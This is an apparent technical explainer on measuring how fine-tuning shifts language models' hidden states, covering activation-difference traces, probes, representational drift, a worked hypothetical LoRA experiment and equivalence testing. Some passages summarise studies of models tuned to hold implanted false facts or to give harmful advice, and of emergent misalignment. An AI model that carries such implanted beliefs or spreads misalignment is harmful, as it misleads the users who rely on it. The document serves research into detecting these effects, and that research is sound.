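δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

To find out what δ contained, they used Patchscope, a method that turns a vector into words. They gave the tuned model a prompt of repeated words, such as "hello → hello", ending in a question mark. They then replaced the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training subject, depending on the type of model. For the cat-loving model, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

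In the steering test, a scaled δ was added to the hidden states while the tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about a method for baking cakes. Overall, the steered answers resembled the training data much more closely than the unsteered ones did.

Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had learned. It received the Patchscope tokens and steered answers, and could also send a few prompts to the base and tuned models. A second agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but could send more prompts. Another language model graded their descriptions from 1 to 5, with 2 for a correct general description:

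| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves is general drift, because it appears on unrelated text, but its direction still depends on the training subject. Centred measures can miss this trace. If training adds the same vector to every hidden state, the covariance, effective rank, participation ratio and CKA don't change. Researchers who use these measures also need to check the average difference between hidden states before and after training.

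### Why fewer examples left a weaker trace

The trace probably arises because all the training documents share a subject. Adding a constant vector to every hidden state can then lower the training loss, and the data give the model no reason to leave that vector out on other text. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the base model's value along δ. If u is δ scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

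h′ = h_tuned − ((h_tuned − h_base)·u) u

This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models the team tested, so the shift had been helping the models predict those documents. On web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on web text rose slightly, but about as much as when the team restored other directions.

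The team suspects overfitting. Each false-fact model had trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all. That is a lot of data with very little variety, so any overfitting was to the subject more than to individual documents.

Adding unrelated web text to the same 40,000 false-fact documents weakened the trace. As few as 4,000 web texts made a clear difference, and with 40,000 no agent averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the harmful-advice models, mixing in ordinary chat data instead weakened the trace without removing it, and most of the harmful behaviour remained, so reducing drift need not undo what the model learned.

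In tests with two sets of false facts on Qwen3 1.7B, training on fewer documents also weakened the trace. Less data therefore does not always mean more distortion. Extra documents on the same subject do not counteract the shared shift, and may reinforce it. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the smaller datasets also gave the model fewer training steps in which to change.

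However, the models trained on fewer documents also learned the false facts less well, which may be why they drifted less. A fairer test would be to train models on small and large datasets until they knew the facts equally well, and then compare their traces. The small dataset could still cause more drift for the same amount of learning.

Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA on three models, so low adapter rank did not cause the trace. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace. These results and the mixing experiment make poor data coverage a more likely cause than a small dataset or low adapter rank.

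*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) reports a similar effect of dataset size on models' outputs. Each of 757 fine-tuned models was described by the probabilities it gave to text from 1,950 test questions, then placed on a two-dimensional map. Models trained on 20,000 examples were more often near the edge of the map, while those trained on 1,000 were closer to the centre. The larger datasets did not consistently improve accuracy.

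The map is only rough evidence of drift because it uses outputs instead of hidden states, and its method, t-SNE, preserves close neighbours better than long distances. The models trained on 20,000 examples may also have trained for more steps. Harada and colleagues measured hidden states separately and found that tuning increased the number of dimensions the training texts occupied from about 60% of the way through the network onward. Fine-tuning on a limited dataset therefore does not always reduce the number of dimensions that representations occupy.

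Drift can occur even when the data never run out. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on new sequences that used only some of its rules, generating every batch fresh. When they removed half the rules, the share of removed rules in the models' output soon fell from about 50% to almost zero. The hidden states still represented removed and retained rules as equivalent, and this changed only after orders of magnitude more steps.

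Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise that accumulates in the weight updates. The output changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the representations changed after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time before the output changed but quadruple the time before the representations did. If the same holds for ordinary fine-tuning, a lower learning rate would leave more time to change a model's behaviour before its representations drift.

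### Changes hidden by a cosine of 0.96

The raw cosine between hidden states before and after tuning can make a substantial change look negligible. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, one at a time. Chopra compared the hidden states directly, and then compared the features that a sparse autoencoder found in them. The autoencoder had been trained on the original model and stayed fixed. The last column below gives the share of the variance in the change that lay along a single direction:

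| Task | Training examples | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 22 | Change along one direction, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 79% |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 68% |
| Safety | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 89% |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 75% |

If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 28%, of that length. This may be a large change if the hidden states share a large offset, as they do in GPT-2's last layer. There, the distance from a typical token average to the common centre is only 30% of the distance from the centre to the origin. If Gemma's hidden states are similarly concentrated, a 28% change is nearly as large as a typical token average's distance from the centre.

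The feature cosine, by contrast, can exaggerate small changes, because each feature is active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. Adding random changes of the same size to the base model's hidden states would show how much of the fall to 0.557 comes from this sensitivity.

Chopra also found changes in features unrelated to the task. For the sentence-pair task, four of the ten most affected features at layer 22 concerned computer code, though ten is a small sample. All the cosines were measured on new examples of the training task, so they can't distinguish targeted change from general drift. Running the same comparison on unrelated text would distinguish the two.

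Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, yet most of the variation in the change at layer 7 lay along one direction (last column). A low-dimensional change after LoRA training is therefore not good evidence that the adapter's rank was too low.

### When internal and output changes differ

The size of an internal change is also a poor guide to how much a model's answers have changed. Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, tuned Llama models of three sizes on four corpora. Each run used a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices and lasted 50 steps. These were the results for the model with 70 billion parameters:

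| Corpus | Internal change | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.48 |
| Seneca's *Letters* | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca instructions | 39.8 | 1.41 |

A crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features for both the base and tuned models, measures internal change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions measures change in output. Fine-tuning on advertising copy changed the features most and the outputs least, while fine-tuning on Alpaca did the reverse. Blackwell suggests that Alpaca mostly redirected features the model already had, whereas the other corpora required new ones.

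Adapter size can't explain these differences, because the adapter was the same in every run. But the evidence for a general inverse relationship is weak. The rank correlation of −0.80 is based on four points, and random orderings of four points give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. The ranking also depends on the measure. Alpaca changed the late layers most according to CKA. Measuring the outputs separately on each corpus's own subject and on unrelated text would make them easier to interpret.

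*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a clearer case in which a model's answers changed but its representation of the text changed little. The task was to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical training data improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it rank human and AI chat messages the wrong way round. The results of linear probes on the hidden states of the texts themselves changed little.

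Laubrock took two models with published checkpoints from each training stage and copied hidden states from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers onward, the states that transferred the change in answers were those after the text, where the prompt asks its question. A researcher who measures only the tokens of an incident report could therefore miss a change in how the model uses the report to answer.

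### Frozen and refitted probes

Comparing two linear probes shows whether information has disappeared or only moved. The researcher trains the frozen probe on the base model and the refitted probe on the tuned model, then tests both on the tuned model's hidden states for new texts:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still readable in the old way |
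| Fails | Works | The information moved but was not lost |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| Works | Fails | The refitted probe had too few examples or a poor fit |

Suppose the base model stores the incident category in the first coordinate of its hidden state, and tuning swaps that coordinate with the second. The frozen probe fails because it still reads the first coordinate, while a refitted probe learns to read the second. The RoBERTa probes for other tasks were all refitted, so they could show that information was lost but not that it had moved.

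Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed both kinds of failure. During continued training, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Applying a linear map and a constant shift to the new hidden states restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Dingeto fitted this map to pairs of old and new hidden states, without labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. In another experiment, training pushed hidden states towards simplified reconstructions of themselves. Even refitted probes then lost accuracy, which was real collapse, but the model's perplexity did not change and so would not have revealed it.

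A constant shift in scores can also make a frozen probe fail. Suppose the probe scores new incidents at 2 and other texts at −2, with a cutoff of 0. If tuning adds 3 to every score, the scores become 5 and 1, and the probe labels every text as a new incident. Its accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 50%. The AUC, which is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, stays at 1 because the ranking hasn't changed. Reporting both accuracy and AUC makes this kind of drift visible.

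Probes trained on a base model can still work after fine-tuning has noticeably rotated the direction that represents a concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, without retraining them, to versions tuned for chat or reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

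Tsatsos also measured 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety. In the reasoning models, these had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was probably general drift and not a specific change to how the models represent harm. Likewise, if tuning on the new incident reports rotates the "safety incident" direction by 25° and directions for unrelated concepts by about as much, the rotation is probably general drift and not a specific effect of the reports.

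### Control tasks for probes

A successful probe does not prove that the model represents a concept, because the probe may have learned the task itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

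They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorising random labels. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

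A control task is stricter than shuffling the labels of individual texts. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores roughly at chance on new texts, because the labels it memorised don't help it there. In a control task, each word keeps the same random label, so the probe can use what it memorised when those words appear in new texts. For incident reports, the researcher could give each site a random label and test the probe on new reports from the same sites. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real category, it may be recognising sites instead of hazards.

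*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity unfairly penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and favours more complex probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe.

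The researcher should run the control task on both the base and the tuned model. Suppose tuning raises a refitted probe's accuracy from 80% to 90% on the new category, but also from 60% to 75% on random site labels. Tuning may only have made individual sites easier to recognise.

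## A fixed-adapter experiment worked from start to finish

The incident-report case calls for an experiment that varies the data while the adapter stays the same. Nobody has run the experiment described here, and its results are hypothetical, but figures credited to a named study are real.

The company can't supply 5,000 reports of a category it has just created, so the researcher uses an older category, "Chemical spill", as a stand-in. It has 15,000 labelled reports. The researcher replaces its name with an arbitrary code, so that the model can't use what it learned about those words in pretraining, and trains the model as if only 50 labelled reports existed. The pretraining data probably still included text about spills, so a truly new category may need more data than this experiment suggests.

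### One adapter, three dataset sizes

The base model has 7 billion parameters and hidden states with 4,096 entries. Every run uses a rank-16 adapter with α = 32 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, Adam with bias correction, and a batch size of 10. These settings stay fixed because any of them can change the result. In *PLoRA* (2025), changing one setting while keeping the others at their best values moved accuracy by up to 14.2% for the learning rate, 13.1% for rank, 11.3% for batch size and 5.9% for α.

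The training sets contain 50, 500 and 5,000 reports, half of them about spills. Each larger set includes all the reports in the smaller ones, so any improvement comes from the added reports and not from drawing a better sample. Kopiczko and colleagues built their training sets the same way, from 200 to 51,200 examples.

A single sample of 50 could still be unusually narrow. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that random sampling covers a task well when the data come from one domain, but not when they come from several. The researcher therefore samples from every site and department, and draws three separate chains of nested sets. She trains on each set with three seeds, which makes nine runs per dataset size.

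The seeds must change the adapter's random start as well as the order of the data, because the random start can influence which direction an adapter learns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied only the order, which would be a mistake here. Using the same three starts at every dataset size keeps the comparison fair.

Separate chains also make it possible to test whether 50 reports determine the direction. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) provide a precedent in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small models from scratch on equal-sized datasets and varied the fraction of examples the two datasets shared. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the fitted CKA between the models rose from 0.45 with no shared examples to 0.57 with identical data. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, it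 rose from 0.80 to 0.87, with more scatter. The image models were far from a CKA of 1 even with identical data, so much of the difference between them came from randomness in training.

They did not vary the size of the datasets, so their results don't show the effect of scarcity. But the researcher can make the same kind of comparison with adapters. If two adapters trained on the same 50 reports with different seeds learn similar spill directions, but two trained on separate sets of 50 do not, 50 reports are too few to determine the direction. If the adapters trained on the same reports also learn different directions, the random start or the optimisation matters too.

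### Matching by epochs, steps or training loss

A fair comparison between dataset sizes needs a rule for how long to train. At a batch size of 10, the length of each run depends heavily on that rule:

| Training reports | Steps in three epochs | Epochs in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 200 |
| 500 | 150 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2 |

Matching runs by epochs means the model sees every report equally often, but smaller datasets then get fewer training steps, so the effects of data size and training length can't be separated. This problem misled researchers about BERT until Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets had failed mostly because it ran for too few steps.

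A run of 15 steps may also end during a temporary disruption, which a researcher could mistake for lasting damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. At a learning rate of 0.0001, all three began to make far more errors within the first few updates. Two then recovered and learned the dialects. The loss only weakly reflected the collapse and the recovery. These runs had no warm-up, which may have made the disruption worse.

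Matching runs by steps avoids this problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gave every run about 1,000 steps by reducing the number of epochs as the dataset grew. In the incident-report experiment, however, the same rule means training on each report 200 times in the smallest set and twice in the largest, so scarcity is confounded with repetition.

Repeating training data is not always harmful. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B lost less general knowledge after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger dataset, when the number of training steps was equal. They chose the learning rate using the largest dataset, so the advantage of repetition in their experiments is unlikely to come from a rate that favoured small datasets.

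*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found the opposite on a task of recognising duplicate questions. Two passes over 283,000 examples took about 15 minutes and gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2. Forty passes over 2,830 examples took 20 minutes and gave 77.2. Although the training times were similar, the model processed 566,000 examples in the first run and 113,200 in the second, so at the same batch size it also took five times as many steps on the larger dataset.

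Matching by training loss means stopping each run when its loss reaches a set value, such as 0.1. The model may reach that value on 50 reports by memorising them, and on 5,000 by learning what a spill is. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, accuracy on the training tokens depended mainly on the number of epochs, and was nearly perfect after 16 epochs with either 200 or 3,200 examples. If the same holds for the incident reports, matching by training loss is almost the same as matching by epochs, and it brings back the difference in steps.

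Stopping early on validation loss can mislead in a similar way. *VWEN* (2026), a study of a small model that paraphrases Vietnamese text, compared training recipes with 1,000 examples each. A recipe that mixed several tasks scored 0.296 on a measure of how well the model controlled the degree of paraphrasing, while the paraphrase-only recipes scored 0.09 to 0.13. But early stopping had ended the paraphrase-only runs after 496 examples, and the mixed run had seen 1,792. Among runs that had seen similar numbers of examples, the mixed recipe scored between two of the others.

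The researcher uses 1,000 steps for the main comparison and measures the hidden states at steps 15, 150, 500 and 1,000. These measurements help with the other two comparisons only if the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, because with a decaying rate, a model at step 150 of a long run differs from one that has finished a 150-step run. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that a constant rate raised validation loss by 0.045 nats at 0.001, LoRA's usual best rate, but made almost no difference at 0.0003. The researcher therefore starts from 0.0003 and checks a higher and a lower rate at each dataset size.

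### Paraphrases or new incidents

A set of 5,000 reports has both more examples and more variety than a set of 50. To separate the two, the researcher writes 100 paraphrases of each of the 50 reports and trains on all 5,000 for the same 1,000 steps:

| Training set | Different incidents | Different texts | Times the model sees each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reports | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 50 reports, 100 paraphrases each | 50 | 5,000 | 2 |
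| 5,000 reports | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

If the paraphrases help, the model needed more varied wording or less repetition. If only the 5,000 reports help, it needed more varied incidents. Paraphrasing can also break up a shared template, so it may correct a direction that had followed the template instead of the hazard.

The paraphrasing model could introduce differences between the sets. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) varied the diversity of training data at fixed sizes of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, and had one model rewrite all the responses to keep their quality similar. The researcher can likewise paraphrase the reports in all three sets with the same model. A strong model may also add facts missing from the original reports. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) raised this concern about GPT-4o, and also tested paraphrases written by the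 model being trained.

A few varied examples may be enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) studied a method in which a teacher model scores answers that a student model writes. Training on 16 prompts with different meanings matched training on the full dataset. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the student keeps writing new answers to the same prompts, but the result is still a reason to test the effect of variety before paying for 5,000 labels.

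Paraphrases don't count as independent evidence in the statistics either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models with 30 questions, each worded six ways, and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. If the probe sets contain several reports of one accident, the researcher should likewise count them as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

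### Raising the rank, then training all the weights

The second arm of the experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the adapter. The researcher trains on the 50 reports with ranks 16, 64 and 256, then with full fine-tuning, and repeats all four runs with the 5,000 reports. This crossed design lets the researcher test whether a higher rank helps only with enough data.

The learning rate needs retuning at every rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* predicts that the best rate falls as 1/√r when the multiplier α/r stays constant, and its experimental results broadly match this prediction. Going from rank 16 to rank 256 would lower the best rate by a factor of four. If α stays fixed instead, so that the multiplier falls as the rank rises, the theory predicts the same best rate at every rank.

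Full fine-tuning needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, between Schulman's factor of 10 and Fireworks' factor of 80. If 0.001 is best for LoRA, the researcher should search from about 0.00001 to 0.0001 for full fine-tuning.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is a good model for the other controls. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same 29,095 examples for 1,818 steps, and runs with the same seed used the same data order. It did not choose checkpoints by performance. But it used only one learning rate for each method, with LoRA's rate 10 times that of full fine-tuning. If the best ratio was closer to 33, the rate for full fine-tuning may have been too high.

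Rank can also affect how quickly a model learns. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that higher ranks reached good accuracy in fewer steps, while lower ranks generally improved with more steps. If rank 256 does better than rank 16 after 1,000 steps, the researcher should extend the rank-16 run to 3,000 steps before attributing the gap to capacity.

Existing results suggest that rank will make little difference to the loss. O'Neill and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples for one epoch. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 128 was within 0.001 nats of rank 64 in every comparison. Full fine-tuning had a lower loss than LoRA in all 72 of their matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. They didn't measure the geometry of the hidden states, so the second arm is still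 needed.

### Three probe sets and a sham run

The researcher runs the same held-out texts through the base model and every tuned model. The target set contains 5,000 spill reports. The related set contains 5,000 incident reports from other categories and a smaller number of news articles about spills. The unrelated set contains recipes and other texts of similar length.

The related set needs both kinds of text because the effects of training can spread to text with a similar subject or a similar task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave on one combination of subject and task, such as giving medical advice, and tested them on all 12 combinations of three subjects and four tasks. The misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same subject. Likewise, tuning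 on spill reports might affect the classification of other incidents more than it affects news about spills. Askin and colleagues also removed near-paraphrases from their data. Similarly, the researcher should remove any held-out report that describes an incident in the training set.

Training will change the model's representations somewhat, whatever the data contain. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that, even without training, adding meaningless padding to a prompt changed the geometry of the hidden states and made existing probes less accurate. The researcher therefore adds a sham run, which trains the same adapter with the same seed on neutral text. To match the run on 50 reports, it must train on 50 neutral texts for 200 epochs.

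A stricter sham run would use the same reports with labels for something else, such as whether the report mentions a weekday. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used similar controls for 12 of the 13 datasets in their study of emergent misalignment. Each control had the same prompts, adapter settings and seed as the harmful version, but harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment on unrelated prompts, so the harmful answers caused the misalignment seen in the other runs, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. The study used only one seed, so the size of the effect could depend on it.

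A sham run on neutral text controls for the effect of fine-tuning in general, while one on relabelled reports also controls for the effect of training on text about incidents. The choice can matter a great deal, because changing only the labels can reshape representations. When Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of image models on identical pictures, the fitted CKA was 0.01 if one model learned shapes and the other digits, but 0.65 if both learned the same combination of shape, digit and colour.

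To calculate the effect of the spill labels, the researcher measures how far each probe set moves along the base model's spill direction, in units of the base model's spread along it:

effect = (target − unrelated, treated run) − (target − unrelated, sham run)

Suppose that spill reports move by 0.30 and unrelated texts by 0.22 in the treated run, and by 0.20 and 0.19 in the sham run with neutral text. Then

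effect = (0.30 − 0.22) − (0.20 − 0.19) = 0.07

Subtracting the shift in the unrelated texts removes general drift, and subtracting the sham run's result removes any tendency of spill reports to move more than recipes regardless of the training. A researcher who looked only at the spill reports would have estimated the effect at 0.30, more than four times the corrected value.

Shifts along one direction can be subtracted because they have a sign and add up, but this doesn't work for distances. If drift moves a report by 0.22 and the spill labels move it by 0.20 at right angles to the drift, the total distance is √(0.22² + 0.20²), or about 0.30. Subtracting 0.22 would leave 0.08, less than half of the labels' real effect.

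### Error in estimated directions

Even if training changes nothing, directions estimated from different small sets of texts will differ. Let v be the true difference between the mean hidden states of two kinds of text, and suppose that each of the d coordinates varies independently between texts with standard deviation σ. With n texts of each kind, each mean has an error variance of σ²/n per coordinate, and the difference between the means has 2σ²/n.

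Two estimates from separate texts share v but not their errors. Their dot product therefore averages |v|². The squared length of each one averages |v|² plus the total error variance, 2dσ²/n. Dividing gives

expected cosine ≈ |v|² / (|v|² + 2dσ²/n)

For d = 4,096, σ = 1 and |v| = 4:

| Texts per class | Total error variance | Expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction |
|---|---|---|
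| 50 | 163.8 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 16.4 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.91 |

With 50 texts per class, two estimates of the same direction look almost unrelated. If the researcher used more texts to estimate the direction for models with larger training sets, the agreement could rise from 0.09 to 0.91 and look exactly like a recovery from collapse, without any change in the model.

The error also makes different directions look less similar than they are. If the true cosine between "chemical spill" and "safety incident" is 0.6 and both estimates use 50 texts per class, the expected cosine between the estimates is only 0.6 × 0.09, or about 0.05. The cosine of 0.01 in the original case is lower still, but such cosines vary more in real hidden states because their variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions.

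Adding ordinary reports, which are easy to find, helps only a little because the mean of the spill reports is still uncertain. With 50 spill reports and 5,000 others, the expected agreement between two estimates rises from 0.09 to 0.16. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) treats the concept examples as fixed and proves that the error variance from the randomly drawn comparison texts is inversely proportional to their number. The proof doesn't require equal variance in every coordinate. The same reasoning applies to the spill reports if they are also a random sample, so each group's total variance can replace dσ² for real hidden states.

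A direction with a length of 4 is weak. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured the direction between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose hidden states have 1,536 entries. Its length was 33 to 61 times σ, depending on the layer. At 33 times σ, two estimates of the direction, each from 50 texts per class, would have an expected cosine of about 0.95. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which may have made them easier to separate. Spill reports and other incident reports share a format and much of their vocabulary, so the distance between them could be far smaller.

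The researcher has to measure that distance, and the raw estimate is too large because error adds to it. With a true length of 4 and 50 texts per class, the estimated direction would be about 13.4 long. Subtracting the expected error variance from the squared length corrects this.

The remedy is to use the same large measuring set for every model, whatever the size of its training set. The researcher also reports split-half agreement, the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the measuring set. With 5,000 texts per class, each half has 2,500, and the formula gives an agreement of 0.83. If r is the split-half agreement, the expected agreement between two full sets is 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.91 here.

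The split-half check should be run within each tuned model, because tuning can make the hidden states more variable and the estimate less precise. Varshney ran an equivalent check on models whose weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. With 4-bit weights, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.965. Split-half agreement within the 4-bit model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction changed by more than the estimate's error. With 8-bit weights, the cosine was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no change in direction.

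The halves should also come from different sites. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When the two halves shared no speakers, the "angry" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" from the other and 0.60 with "surprise", so the two emotions were hard to tell apart. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions in the full set came from shared speakers. Directions for two kinds of incident could also look similar because their reports came from the same sites.

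### Reading the results

Suppose the experiment gives these average participation ratios on the unrelated probe set, where the base model has 120. Across seeds, the standard deviation is 5:

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reports | 40 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| 50 reports, 100 paraphrases each | 50 | – | – | – |
| 5,000 reports | 110 | 112 | 111 | 113 |
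| Sham run, 50 neutral texts | 85 | – | – | – |

At rank 16, increasing the dataset from 50 to 5,000 reports restores 70 of the 80 lost dimensions. The paraphrases restore only 10, so most of the recovery comes from having different incidents. Raising the rank makes no clear difference at either dataset size. The sham run loses 35 dimensions, so nearly half of the loss would probably have happened with any 50 texts repeated 200 times. For the newly invented category, the researcher should collect reports of different incidents before trying a larger adapter.

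The crossed design would also show whether data and rank were both limits. Suppose instead that, with 5,000 reports, the participation ratio had been 70 at rank 16 and 110 at rank 64. Raising the rank would then have added 40 dimensions with 5,000 reports but only 2 with 50 reports.

The same adapter avoided collapse when trained on more and better data, so the adapter did not force the collapse. A lower learning rate or a penalty on drift might also have prevented it with only 50 reports.

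If the collapse persists with 5,000 reports, the cause may be something other than the adapter. The larger dataset may still lack variety, the learning rate may be too high, or the base model may lack the features the task needs. On the target reports, a drop to one or two dimensions may simply mean that the model has learned to separate two classes.

| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| At equal steps, 5,000 reports prevent the collapse but paraphrases don't | The 50 reports covered too few kinds of incident, and the adapter did not force the collapse |
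| Paraphrases prevent it too | The wording was too uniform or the repetition too great, and new incidents may not be necessary |
| The 50-report model looks collapsed after three epochs but not after 1,000 steps | The short run ended too early |
| The collapse persists with 5,000 reports, but a higher rank with a tuned learning rate prevents it | Rank was a limit, unless a longer run at rank 16 also prevents it |
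| Only full fine-tuning prevents it | Something about LoRA other than rank may be responsible, such as its random start or how it trains |
| It persists in every run, including full fine-tuning | Adapter rank alone can't explain it, and the data, training recipe and base model need further tests |
| The sham run collapses as much as the treated run | The cause is probably fine-tuning of this kind and length, not the spill reports |
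| Split-half agreement is low | The cosine can't show whether the direction changed, and the measuring set needs more texts |

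## What a null result does and does not show

A null result is a failure to detect a difference. If the researcher raises the adapter's rank and the representations stay collapsed, she can conclude that rank was not the cause only if her experiment could have detected an effect of rank large enough to matter.

### A gap of 0.33 points is not equivalence

In the placement task, Fireworks AI found a difference of 0.33 points between the tuned rank-32 adapter and full fine-tuning, or one of the 300 test problems. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.33 to +5.00 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a 4-point advantage for either method. Fireworks notes that the result is not evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

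As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that there are too few data to detect one. An equivalence test separates the two. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference she would treat as negligible. One test then asks whether the data rule out a true difference below the negative margin, and another asks whether they rule out one above the positive margin. If both do so at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a shortcut, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Together with the usual test for a difference, this gives four possible outcomes:

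| 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Includes zero | Inside the margin | Equivalent |
| Excludes zero | Inside the margin | Different, but by too little to matter |
| Excludes zero | Not inside the margin | Different, and perhaps by enough to matter |
| Includes zero | Not inside the margin | Undetermined |

The placement result is undetermined at a margin of 2 points. Its 95% interval is 9.33 points wide and extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 9.33 / (2 × 1.96), or about 2.4 points. The 90% interval is then 0.33 ± 1.645 × 2.4, or about −3.6 to +4.2, which extends past the margin in both directions.

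Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test problems, a narrower interval takes many more of them:

| Goal, with a margin of 2 points | Times as many problems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The interval just fits, if the observed difference is 0 | 3.8 | 1,150 |
| The interval just fits, if the observed difference is still 0.33 | 5.5 | 1,650 |
| An 80% chance of passing, if the true difference is 0 | 12 | 3,600 |

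Four times as many problems would almost never be enough. Even if the two methods were equally good, the observed difference would rarely be exactly zero, and even a small difference would push the interval past the margin. For an 80% chance of passing, Lakens replaces 1.645 with 1.645 + 1.282, which allows a 10% chance of failure on each side.

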